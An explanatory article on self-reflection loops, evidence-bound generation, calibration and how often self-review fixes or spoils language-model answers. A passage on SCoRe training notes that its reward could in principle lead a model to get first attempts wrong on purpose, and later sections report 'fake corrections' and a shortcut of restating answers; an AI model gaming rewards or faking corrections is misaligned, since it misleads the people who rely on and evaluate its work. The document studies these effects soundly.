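# Self-reflection and evidence-bound reasoning in language models

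## What it means for an answer to be accountable

Self-reflection and evidence-bound generation are two ways for a language model to answer a question. In self-reflection, the model reviews its draft answer, then keeps it, revises it, looks for evidence or declines to answer. In evidence-bound generation, every claim must rest on an identified source; otherwise, the system marks the claim as unsupported or leaves it out. A claim is the smallest statement that someone can check separately. Researchers and developers propose both methods as ways to make answers accountable, so that another person can check them and find out where an error came from.

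### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine the strength of the connections between simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set these numbers in stages. In pre-training, they adjust the weights on an immense amount of text so that the network better predicts the next token, a word-sized piece of text. As *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out, this objective is defined only by what probably comes next, not by questions and answers. In post-training, developers refine the resulting base model with further examples and with rewards, some based on human ratings and some on automatic checks of mathematics or code.

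A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers a question. The model takes its input text (the question, the developer's instructions, any documents the system has added) and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning first, and the answer then continues from that text. Everything in the answer therefore comes from the weights or from the text supplied. The weights contain no index of documents, so a model that writes a date from memory has no record of where the date came from.

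Retrieval searches the web or a private collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before it writes. The search can be simple. *Self-Reflective Chain-of-Thought (SRCoT)* (Broszio, Hoffmann and Paschke, 2026) used BM25, a long-established formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, and ran the whole system on a laptop. Retrieval gives readers sources to check, but it does not ensure that the model uses them. According to research summarised in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), large models tend to answer wrongly instead of declining when the supplied passages are insufficient. Models also often answer correctly from memory in that situation, so a correct answer shown beside a retrieved passage may not be based on it.

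Fluent text can be false because fluency and truth depend on different things in the training data. This failure is usually called hallucination, which *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines as fluent content that is factually inaccurate or lacks the support of external evidence. The two differ, since a statement can lack support and still be true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A network can learn spelling because it follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but birthdays follow no pattern. A network that has learned what a date looks like can always produce one, whether or not the right one was in its training data.

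Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on how often a base model gets facts wrong. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This is because facts seen once serve as a proxy for facts never seen, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The bound assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the training text, which pre-training encourages. Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose announcing a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, answering raises the expected score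 only when the model is more than 90% confident.

Whether hallucination is inevitable depends on how it is defined. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a true answer function on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system which answers from a fixed database, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", never hallucinates. These results seem compatible because the proof counts any mismatch with the right answer as a failure, while Kalai and colleagues accept declining to answer. The reply is more useful for accountability because it allows for a system that can answer few questions and says "I don't know" to the rest.

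### Three questions about an answer

Accountability is ordinarily a relation between people. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) gives the general definition that an agent is accountable to a forum if the forum can request information about the agent's actions, discuss it with the agent and sanction the agent. Its example is Magna Carta, which let twenty-five barons demand redress from the king of England and enforce it. Since a text cannot be sanctioned, the OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of an intergovernmental set of principles for AI, places the duty on the organisations and individuals who develop, deploy or operate a system.

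Yet the relation between people needs something from the text. As *LAAF* (2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability in language-model applications, argues, an organisation cannot explain or correct an output if it has no means of recognising the output as wrong. An accountable answer, in the narrower sense, is one that gives people those means. Three questions test for it:

1. Can someone else check the answer?
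2. Can someone trace an error to the step that caused it?
3. Does the system signal when it lacks grounds?

In a fully invented example, a user asks a model when the Velmar Bridge opened and who designed it. The model replies that the bridge opened in 1931 and that Anton Reuss designed it. The year is right, but the designer was Greta Holm. Reuss, who is better known, built two other bridges on the same river. Nothing in the reply's wording distinguishes the true claim from the false one.

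The bare reply fails on the first question. A reader can research the bridge, but the reply doesn't help with that, whereas a link to the right page of the town archive would reduce the work to a minute's reading. Even an accurate answer may not give this kind of help. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, but the chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources. Several also presented rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A reader who had the source of the rule could catch that error quickly.

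The second question is how to repair a wrong answer. The reply might name "Anton Reuss" because the search found nothing about the designer and the model filled the gap from memory, because the search found the archive page but the model did not use it, because the search found a page that was wrong, or because a review step replaced "Holm" in the draft. Each cause produces the same sentence but needs a different fix. To tell these causes apart, an operator needs a trace, the saved record of drafts, critiques, retrieved passages and decisions behind an answer. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a business system that logs every search, tool use and model call, so that an operator can see which passages came back, what prompt went to the model, what it returned and how each check scored the result. Such a log shows which step failed, but not why the network produced one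 name rather than another within that step.

The third question is about abstention, which means declining to answer or leaving out a claim because the evidence is not good enough. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built on questions that models should not answer directly, counts admissions of ignorance or high uncertainty and objections to the question itself as abstention, but not direct answers without adequate caveats. For the bridge, a good partial abstention would give the year and add that the system found no reliable source for the designer.

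Late-2026 results show that knowing a lot and abstaining well are separate abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 67, implying that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. When it didn't answer correctly, it therefore gave a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining or answering in part. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer in only 4% of such cases, the lowest rate on the benchmark.

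An answer can be true without being accountable. If the model had replied only that the Velmar Bridge opened in 1931, from memory and without a source or a log, it would have been right, but a reader could not have confirmed that from the reply. Now suppose the system retrieves a tourist leaflet that wrongly credits Reuss as the designer, and the reply links the name to the leaflet. That answer is false but accountable, because a reader can open the leaflet, compare it with the archive and see where the mistake entered. Accountability does not prevent errors, but it makes them easier to find when someone checks.

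### Confidence and calibration

A system can signal that it lacks grounds for an answer only if something in it varies with how good those grounds are. Researchers commonly use three measures of confidence.

**Probability of the words.** The model assigns a probability to each token as it writes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, write the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* as the product

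$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1}).$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the answer, and each factor is the probability of one token given the question and the earlier tokens. If a name takes three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is about 0.68. The product shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often take its *T*-th root, which is about 0.88 in this example.

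Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when the prompt asks how sure it is, such as "I am 80% sure". If ordinary users see any measure of confidence, they see this one.

**Agreement across repeated samples.** Software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the answers by meaning. *LAAF* gives an example in which ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one. The entropy, a measure of spread, is about 0.80, compared with 0 if all ten agreed and 1.10 for an even three-way split. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it cannot catch an error that the model repeats every time. If all ten samples wrongly named Anton Reuss, the entropy would be 0 and the model would appear certain.

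The three can disagree about the same answer, and even a single measure can change with how researchers take it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models on four question sets fixed and measured each answer's word probability, changing only the text that came before it. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed which was better calibrated, stated confidence or word probability. *Certainty robustness* (2026) notes that word probabilities reflect what sounds plausible given the training data, not verified fact, and no protocol removes this limit. Reuss may be a probable name only because he appears often in writing about bridges.

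Calibration is the match between confidence and how often the answers are right. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure she uses. For a small numerical example, let models A and B each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A attaches a confidence of 0.7 to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, and it gives no hint about which 30 answers are wrong. Model B attaches 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 0.6 to the other 50, of which 30 are right. Its confidence is 0.1 too high on the 0.9 group and exact on the 0.6 group. The expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the size of each group, is

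$$0.5 \times |0.8 - 0.9| + 0.5 \times |0.6 - 0.6| = 0.05.$$

Model B is slightly worse calibrated but more useful, because a reader who has time to check only half the answers knows which half to check. A good calibration score therefore doesn't guarantee that a system can identify its own errors.

A model's calibration score can also improve for reasons that have little to do with its confidence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence. If that confidence is 0.9 and accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the calibration error falls from 0.2 to 0.1, even though the model is no better at recognising its mistakes.

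Developers' published reports make it hard to tell how well calibrated current models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. An older exception is the GPT-4 report, which showed good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and worse calibration after reinforcement learning.

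### What the two methods would do with the bridge

In self-reflection, the model would reread its reply about the Velmar Bridge and look for what is wrong or missing. Broszio and colleagues define the term as a system monitoring its own draft for evidence, constraints and missing information, then taking an action such as searching again, revising or abstaining. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) uses it more loosely for any case in which a model reflects on its own output rather than someone else's. If all goes well, the model identifies the designer as the unsupported claim, a search finds the archive page, and Holm replaces Reuss. If the model relies only on its weights for the review, the association that produced Reuss in the draft can still lead it to approve him, and it might also change the correct year.

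Evidence-bound generation would treat the reply as two claims and require a source for each. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, apply a similar procedure to scientific claims. They break a claim into minimal conditions, test each condition against the available evidence, and then support the claim, refute it or abstain. In the bridge example, the archive page gives 1931, so the system keeps the year and links to the page. If the same page names Holm as the designer, the claim about Reuss fails and the system can correct it. If the page does not mention the designer, the system drops the claim or marks it as unsupported. If the tourist leaflet were the only source available, the system would keep the false claim and link it to the leaflet, which does name Reuss.

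## How a self-reflection loop works

A self-reflection loop is a program that calls a language model several times and copies text from one call into the next. The model keeps no memory between calls, so a critique can be based only on the model's weights and the text the program supplies. In most designs, the model writes a draft, which is then critiqued. The program reads a decision from the critique, and the model revises the draft until a stopping rule ends the loop.

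```
draft    = model(question)
evidence = none
record   = [draft]

repeat at most 4 times:
    critique = model(question, draft, evidence)
    add critique to record
    decision = read_decision(critique)

    if decision is "keep":     return draft
    if decision is "decline":  return "I don't know"
    if decision is "search":
        add search results to evidence
        go to the next round

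    draft = model(question, record, evidence)
    add draft to record

return draft
```

Only three lines call the model, and each call comes with its own instructions. For the invented Velmar Bridge, a run that goes well might look like this:

| Call | Text the model receives | Text the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The question | The bridge opened in 1931. Anton Reuss designed it. |
| First critique | The question and the draft | Nothing supports the designer's name. Search for it. |
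| Second critique | The question, the draft and the archive page | The page names Greta Holm. Replace Reuss. |
| Revision | The question, the draft, both critiques and the archive page | The bridge opened in 1931. Greta Holm designed it. |

Ordinary software handles the decision and the stopping rule. A critique is free text, so it must include something the software can read reliably. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) either fixed the number of rounds or had the model write a stopping indicator, such as a score, into its critique. It allowed at most four rounds and included all the earlier drafts and critiques in each revision call, so that the model could avoid repeating a mistake.

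A loop can stop for reasons that have little to do with whether the answer is right. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) gives each draft an error score based on agreement across five samples, the model's stated confidence, and the model's own check that each reasoning step follows from the one before. The loop ends after three rounds, or earlier if the score changes by less than 0.05 or the answer returns to what it was two rounds before. If the score worsens by more than 0.1, the program restores the previous draft. Without this rollback, revisions worsened the score on 15.6% of tasks, compared with 8.2% with it. But every part of the score comes from the model, so the loop can stop on an error that the model repeats with confidence.

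The limit on rounds also means that, in the pseudocode above, a draft written in the fourth round goes to the user without being critiqued. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition for mathematical answers. The same candidate must pass two checks, one that puts the answer back into the conditions of the problem and another that follows the reasoning claim by claim. If the candidate changes, it must pass both again. On 170 competition problems, this method scored 13.5 percentage points above the best published method it was compared with, averaged over seven model settings. But if the budget runs out before a candidate passes both checks, the system may still return the latest one. A trace should therefore record which rule ended the loop.

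### Where the critique gets its information

Researchers published four influential designs in 2023. They differ mainly in what the critique has to go on besides the draft.

In Self-Refine, the same model writes the draft, the critique and the revision, without outside feedback. It is instructed to write critiques that point to a specific phrase and propose a specific change. In one example, the draft was a program that added the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time. In its critique, the model called this slow and suggested the formula *n*(*n*+1)/2, which it then used in the revision. In another task, ChatGPT rewrote texts to reverse their sentiment. It scored 43.2 with specific critiques, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none.

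On mathematics problems, by contrast, ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, so the revision step had almost no feedback to use. A wrong step in a smooth derivation is much harder to spot in a draft than slow code, and a wrong name such as Reuss is harder still.

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) also relied on the model alone but changed its input. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check the draft's facts, answers them, and then revises the draft. For example, a model asked for politicians born in New York listed Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where Clinton was born, it answered Chicago, and it left her out of the revised list.

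A model tends to repeat its own mistake when that mistake is in its input, so it matters whether the input includes the draft when the model answers the checking questions. On list questions of this kind, 17% of the names that Llama 65B gave were right. The figure rose to 29% when the model wrote the checking questions and their answers in one call that included the draft, and to 36% when it answered them in a separate call without the draft. Much of this gain came from deleting names. The average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

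*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 critical survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, describes such lists as exceptionally well suited to self-correction because the model can check each item with an easier question. There is no easier question for checking who designed the bridge, and asking again in a fresh call would probably produce Reuss again. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise objects that the method may confirm wrong answers without external data.

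*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds a signal that an attempt has failed. The method suits agents, which are models that act in several steps and can retry a task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short lesson about what went wrong, and the program adds that lesson to the input of the next attempt. The program usually keeps one to three lessons. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an attempt counted as failed if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions. With this simple rule as the signal, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks.

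For question answering, the failure signal came from comparing the model's answer with the correct one. Kamoi and colleagues call this setting unrealistic because a deployed system doesn't have the correct answer. The design is still used for tasks that provide their own failure signal. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes a new plan whenever an evaluator scores it zero and keeps at most three such plans.

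In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the critique includes the output of a tool. To check a factual answer, the model writes a search query, and the program returns up to 400 characters from the top web page. To check a calculation, the program runs code and returns the result. The loop makes up to three corrections and stops early if the answer stays the same twice in a row.

Gou and colleagues also ran the loop without the tool, so the model had to write the evidence itself. On AmbigNQ, a set of factual questions, ChatGPT's first answers matched the reference 51.8% of the time. Review without search raised this to 55.2%, and review with search raised it to 62.0%. The tool mattered less on school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.0% without it and to 78.2% with it.

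Some of the gain from search may come from the search results themselves rather than from reviewing the draft, since a system can also search before it writes. Gou and colleagues tested this by adding the loop to a system whose first answer already drew on search results. The score rose from 52.0% to 60.4% on AmbigNQ but fell from 39.1% to 37.9% on HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several pages. Kamoi and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that models revise well when the feedback is reliable, and that the main difficulty is producing such feedback. Self-RAG and similar systems address this by building the loop around retrieved sources.

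### Review that comes from training

The 2023 designs relied on prompts and used models without further training. Later work trained models to review their own answers. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoRe, an early success. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. SCoRe gives the model two attempts at each problem. Before the second attempt, the model is told that its first solution might contain an error, but not whether it does. In one example, the first attempt works out the remainder of 192 divided by 7 as 1. The second reduces the factors first and gets the correct answer, 3.

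Simpler training did not produce this kind of self-correction. When Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on recorded corrections, the second attempt was at most 1.8 percentage points better than the first. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved both attempts but not the gain from the first to the second. A model can earn full reward on the training problems either by learning to find and fix mistakes or by learning to give the best possible first answer and then restate it, and training tends to produce the second strategy.

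SCoRe counters this in two stages. In the first, the model earns reward only for the second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The first answers therefore keep their mistakes, and the model has to learn to change them. In the second stage both attempts earn reward, with a bonus for progress. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the reward, leaving aside a small penalty for drifting from the original model, is

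$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1).$$

If α = 2, for example, the model earns 3 for correcting a wrong answer and loses 1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Repeating an answer never earns the bonus, so the model earns 2 for giving the right answer twice and 0 for repeating a wrong one.

Under this formula, whenever α is above 1, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, a wrong first attempt followed by a right one earns more reward than two right attempts. A model could therefore, in principle, learn to get the first attempt wrong on purpose. There is no sign that this happened. First-attempt accuracy on competition mathematics was 60.0% both with and without the bonus, compared with 52.6% for the original model. Second-attempt accuracy was 64.4% with the bonus and 62.6% without it. The original model's accuracy had dropped to 41.4% on its second attempt, which means that much of what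 SCoRe taught was to leave right answers alone. The training covered only one round of correction, on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers.

Reasoning models, which write a long passage of reasoning before the visible answer, now do much of their reviewing there. Some developers train for this directly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that earns reward for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before it finalises them. A trained verifier judges the proofs, and a further check on the verifier reduces how many faults it invents. In a reasoning model, the whole loop happens in one stream of text, and no separate program reads the decision. The model always reviews with its draft in context, the arrangement that worked least well in Chain-of-Verification.

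Most of this checking happens before the model has a complete answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label the steps in 1,260 pieces of written reasoning. On average, each piece contained 19.1 checks on individual steps and 6.1 on the final answer. When a check on a step led to an explicit correction, 64% of the original steps were right, compared with 84% of the replacements.

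Reviews after the first complete answer change much less. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after their first candidate answers to five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of these passages confirmed the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The passages took up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

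Kang and colleagues also trained two smaller models on reasoning that contained either one or six candidate answers. The models trained on six were about 4 points more accurate, but only 0.3 points of that gain came from later corrections, and the rest came from better first answers. Training on repeated review had mostly taught the models to answer correctly the first time, which is similar to the shortcut that SCoRe was designed to prevent.

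In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline within a single piece of reasoning. When they inserted prompts that pointed to an error, Qwen3-8B truly corrected it 67.1% of the time during its first solution. In later solutions, it mostly made what they call fake corrections, changing the wording but continuing with the faulty logic.

### Checking claims while the model is still writing

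If late reviews achieve little, an outside check could run earlier. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (November 2026) check each mathematical claim as the model writes it. For example, partway through a solution, the model might write (*x*+2)² = *x*² + 2*x* + 4, where the middle term should be 4*x*.

1. A program scans the text as it arrives and extracts each completed equation. It skips definitions, trivial claims, and equations with different symbols on the two sides, such as *x*² + 2*x* + 1 = 0, which usually state a condition to solve.
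2. SymPy, a computer algebra system, puts sample values into both sides. For *x* = 1 the left side is 9 and the right side is 7, so the claim fails. Meanwhile the model keeps writing.
3. The program interrupts the model and deletes everything after the faulty line, but keeps the line itself.
4. It adds a message that begins "Wait, the line above is not correct", gives the two values that disagree, and ends with a promise to redo the step. The model continues from there.

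The program interrupts the model only when a check fails. If SymPy cannot evaluate a claim or runs out of time, the model carries on. The program interrupts at most three times per question and never supplies the right step.

Elimelech and colleagues tested three openly available models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, five times each.

| Model | Right without checks | Right with checks | Extra tokens | Answers interrupted |
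|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 6% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 7% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 7% | 21.8% |

Each check took about 25 milliseconds or less on an ordinary processor, without another call to a model. Interruptions came quickly, discarding only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens on average. Most of the extra tokens came from the model redoing its work.

Accuracy rose by 6.0 to 10.2 points among answers with a failed check and hardly changed among the others, which is consistent with how the method works. The method helped most on problems that Qwen3-30B solved only some of the time. This makes sense, since a warning about a mistake is useful only to a model that can do the step correctly. Qwen3-4B improved only slightly, and the number of problems it got right all five times rose from 254 to 255.

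The checker's main limit is that it misses many errors. Depending on the model, it found a fault in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers that the models gave without it. It cannot detect a misread question, a poor strategy or an error in prose, and it can wrongly reject an equation that holds only under the problem's assumptions. It also could not check who designed the bridge, because no calculation can show that.

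The inserted message reads as if the model had noticed the mistake, but a separate program found it. Someone who later reads the reasoning trace could credit the model with an ability it did not show, unless the trace marks which sentences the program wrote.

### How self-reflection differs from similar methods

Step-by-step reasoning becomes self-reflection only when the model goes back to something it has written and assesses it. Even a long solution contains no self-reflection if it runs straight from the question to the answer. Reasoning models mix self-reflection with ordinary reasoning, so Lee and colleagues had to label individual steps to tell them apart.

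Sampling and voting, usually called self-consistency, means sampling a model repeatedly and taking the most common answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this typically improves step-by-step reasoning by 10 to 20 percentage points. No sample contains a critique of another, and the model doesn't revise any of them. Voting removes errors that vary from sample to sample, but not errors that most samples share.

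A loop with one critique and one revision uses three model calls, so a fair test would compare it with a vote among at least three samples. Kamoi and colleagues found that many studies omit this comparison. Voting and revision can also be combined. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, Kumar and colleagues gained 7.4 points by voting over 32 separate attempts, and 10.5 points by sampling 16 attempts and having the SCoRe model revise each one once.

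Review by a different model uses different weights, which may not contain the same error. *Enhancing reasoning accuracy in large language models during inference time* (2026) reserves the term self-reflection for a single model that critiques and revises its own solution. By that definition, telling a model to act as a strict reviewer is still self-reflection, because the same weights generate both the answer "Reuss" and the review of it. Real-time claim checking is a borderline case because the model revises its own text, but SymPy finds the errors.

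## How often a second look fixes answers and how often it spoils them

When a model reviews its own draft, it can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Most studies report only the accuracy before and after the review, which does not show how often each happened. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, recovers both numbers by scoring the same questions before and after the review under the same rule.

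### The break-even condition

Let *p*₀ be the share of answers that are right before the review. The correction rate *c* is the share of initially wrong answers that the review makes right, and the corruption rate *g* is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. Wrong answers make up 1 − *p*₀ of the total, so corrections add (1 − *p*₀)*c* to the accuracy. Right answers make up *p*₀, so corruptions subtract *p*₀*g*. If *p*₁ is the accuracy after the review, then

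$$p_1 - p_0 = (1 - p_0)\,c - p_0\,g.$$

This is bookkeeping. It holds for any set of answers scored twice, however the model works. The review raises accuracy only if the first term is larger than the second, which means

$$c > \frac{p_0}{1 - p_0}\,g.$$

The multiplier in front of *g* is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It is 3 for a model that starts at 75% accuracy and 19 for a model that starts at 95%.

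Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions, and both have a correction rate of 30% and a corruption rate of 4%.

| | Model at 75% | Model at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 250 | 50 |
| Wrong drafts corrected | 75 | 15 |
| Right drafts | 750 | 950 |
| Right drafts corrupted | 30 | 38 |
| Accuracy after review | 79.5% | 92.7% |

The same reviewing behaviour raises the weaker model's accuracy and lowers the stronger model's. To break even, the stronger model would have to correct 76% of its errors. If it spoiled more than 1/19 (about 5.3%) of its correct answers, it would lose accuracy even if it corrected every error.

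Stronger models have less to gain from a second look, even if they review just as well, because they have fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. Their remaining errors may also be harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) reports that a weaker model corrected 26.8% of its own errors and a stronger one only 16.7%.

The two rates also depend on what the prompt contains. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs it had written that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included text that another model, Mistral, had written to help with the task, it broke 100. A corruption rate measured with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

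### GPT-4 reviews its own mathematics

The best-known evidence against intrinsic self-correction, in which a model reviews its answer with no outside information, comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 answered 200 school mathematics problems sampled from the GSM8K test set, reviewed its answers, and then answered again using its own feedback. It got 191 right at first, 183 after one round of review and 178 after two.

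Other models also lost accuracy, some much more. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options there often look somewhat relevant, so a request to find problems can push the model towards one of them. The wording of the request mattered too. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 91.5% to 88.0% on GSM8K when asked to report any serious problems, but only to 91.0% when asked to verify its answer and explain.

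GPT-4 spoiled eight more answers than it fixed, but the totals don't show how many it fixed. Reitich points out that only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so GPT-4 made between 0 and 9 corrections and between 8 and 17 corruptions. The correction rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The corruption rate was at least 4%, which is high for a model that started with 21 right answers for every wrong one.

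In a second experiment, a program compared each answer with the known solution and let GPT-4 revise only the wrong ones. The number of right answers rose from 191 to 195, which means GPT-4 corrected exactly four. The corruption rate was zero by design, so accuracy could not have fallen however badly the model reviewed.

Even random guessing would look like self-correction in this setting. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so for each one the model got wrong, a program could try up to two other options at random and fix half of the wrong answers. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it actually reached with this kind of help. The hard part is deciding which answers to change, and in both cases that decision depended on already having the solutions.

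Huang and colleagues also objected to comparing a reviewed answer with a single draft, because two rounds of their procedure take five model calls. Only a comparison with a vote over the same number of responses can show whether a critique adds more than another independent attempt would.

This comparison tested debate, a relative of self-reflection in which copies of one model criticise each other's answers. On GSM8K, a single answer from GPT-3.5 was right 76.7% of the time.

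| Responses per question | Debate | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate scored more than six points higher than a single answer, but two to five points lower than a vote using the same amount of compute. Voting doesn't require the model to judge which answer is right, which is still difficult for newer models. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer in eight samples on 54.7% of 86 competition problems, but picked a right one on only 41.9%.

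A fair test of review gives the first prompt the same task instructions as the review prompt. In the published results for Self-Refine, the score on one writing task rose from 44.0 to 67.0 after review, but the review prompt had described the task more fully than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8 and review lowered the score to 75.1.

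### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

Newer models gain from review on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models without outside feedback. One task was SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a formula holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. The harder question sets included BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions.

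The table gives the share of all answers that the review fixed and spoiled. The BBEH and HLE columns cover multiple-choice questions.

| Model | SAT fixed | SAT spoiled | BBEH fixed | BBEH spoiled | HLE fixed | HLE spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5% | 2.1% | 8.5% | 9.8% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 0.4% | 7.0% | 3.3% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
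| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% | 0.4% | 15.5% | 9.8% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini Pro (3 Preview; 2.5 on HLE) | 3.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

On SAT, review removed about two thirds of the errors on average and spoiled almost no correct answers. On the other two sets, it often spoiled nearly as many answers as it fixed, and for two models on BBEH it spoiled more than it fixed.

These shares understate the corruption rate because they are percentages of all answers, not just of those that were right at first. Claude Haiku 4.5 initially got 35% of the BBEH questions right, so when it spoiled 13.3% of all answers, it spoiled 38% of its right ones. On HLE, it initially got 11% right and spoiled about three quarters of those.

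Its accuracy on HLE nevertheless rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, because it began with eight wrong answers for every right one. The rise was not statistically significant, and the model seems to have been guessing again more than correcting its mistakes. Second answers unrelated to the first would be right equally often whether the first was right or wrong. The model's second answers were right 23% of the time after a right answer and 12% after a wrong one, so it kept less than a quarter of its right answers.

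To test whether ease of checking explains the differences, Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate the tasks in BBEH on how easy their answers were to verify and how much reasoning they needed. The average gain from review had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of verification and 0.54 with the amount of reasoning needed, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Tasks rated low on both, such as recommending a film, gained almost nothing or lost accuracy. The ratings come from models, so the figures are only indicative. The experiments also didn't include voting, so part of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

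Recalled facts are near the bottom of this scale. The question "Who designed the Velmar Bridge?" contains no constraint that the answer "Anton Reuss" could violate, so a second look will probably correct few such answers and spoil some. Some facts are exceptions because they have consequences the model can check. For example, a model that also recalls that Reuss died before the bridge was planned could rule him out.

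Direct evidence on recalled facts is slightly more favourable than this argument suggests. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) had two small Qwen models review their answers to short factual questions from TriviaQA. The models changed 11% to 19% of their answers, for a net gain of between one and five percentage points. Most of the changes therefore either cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another, so readers have little reason to trust a revised answer more than the original.

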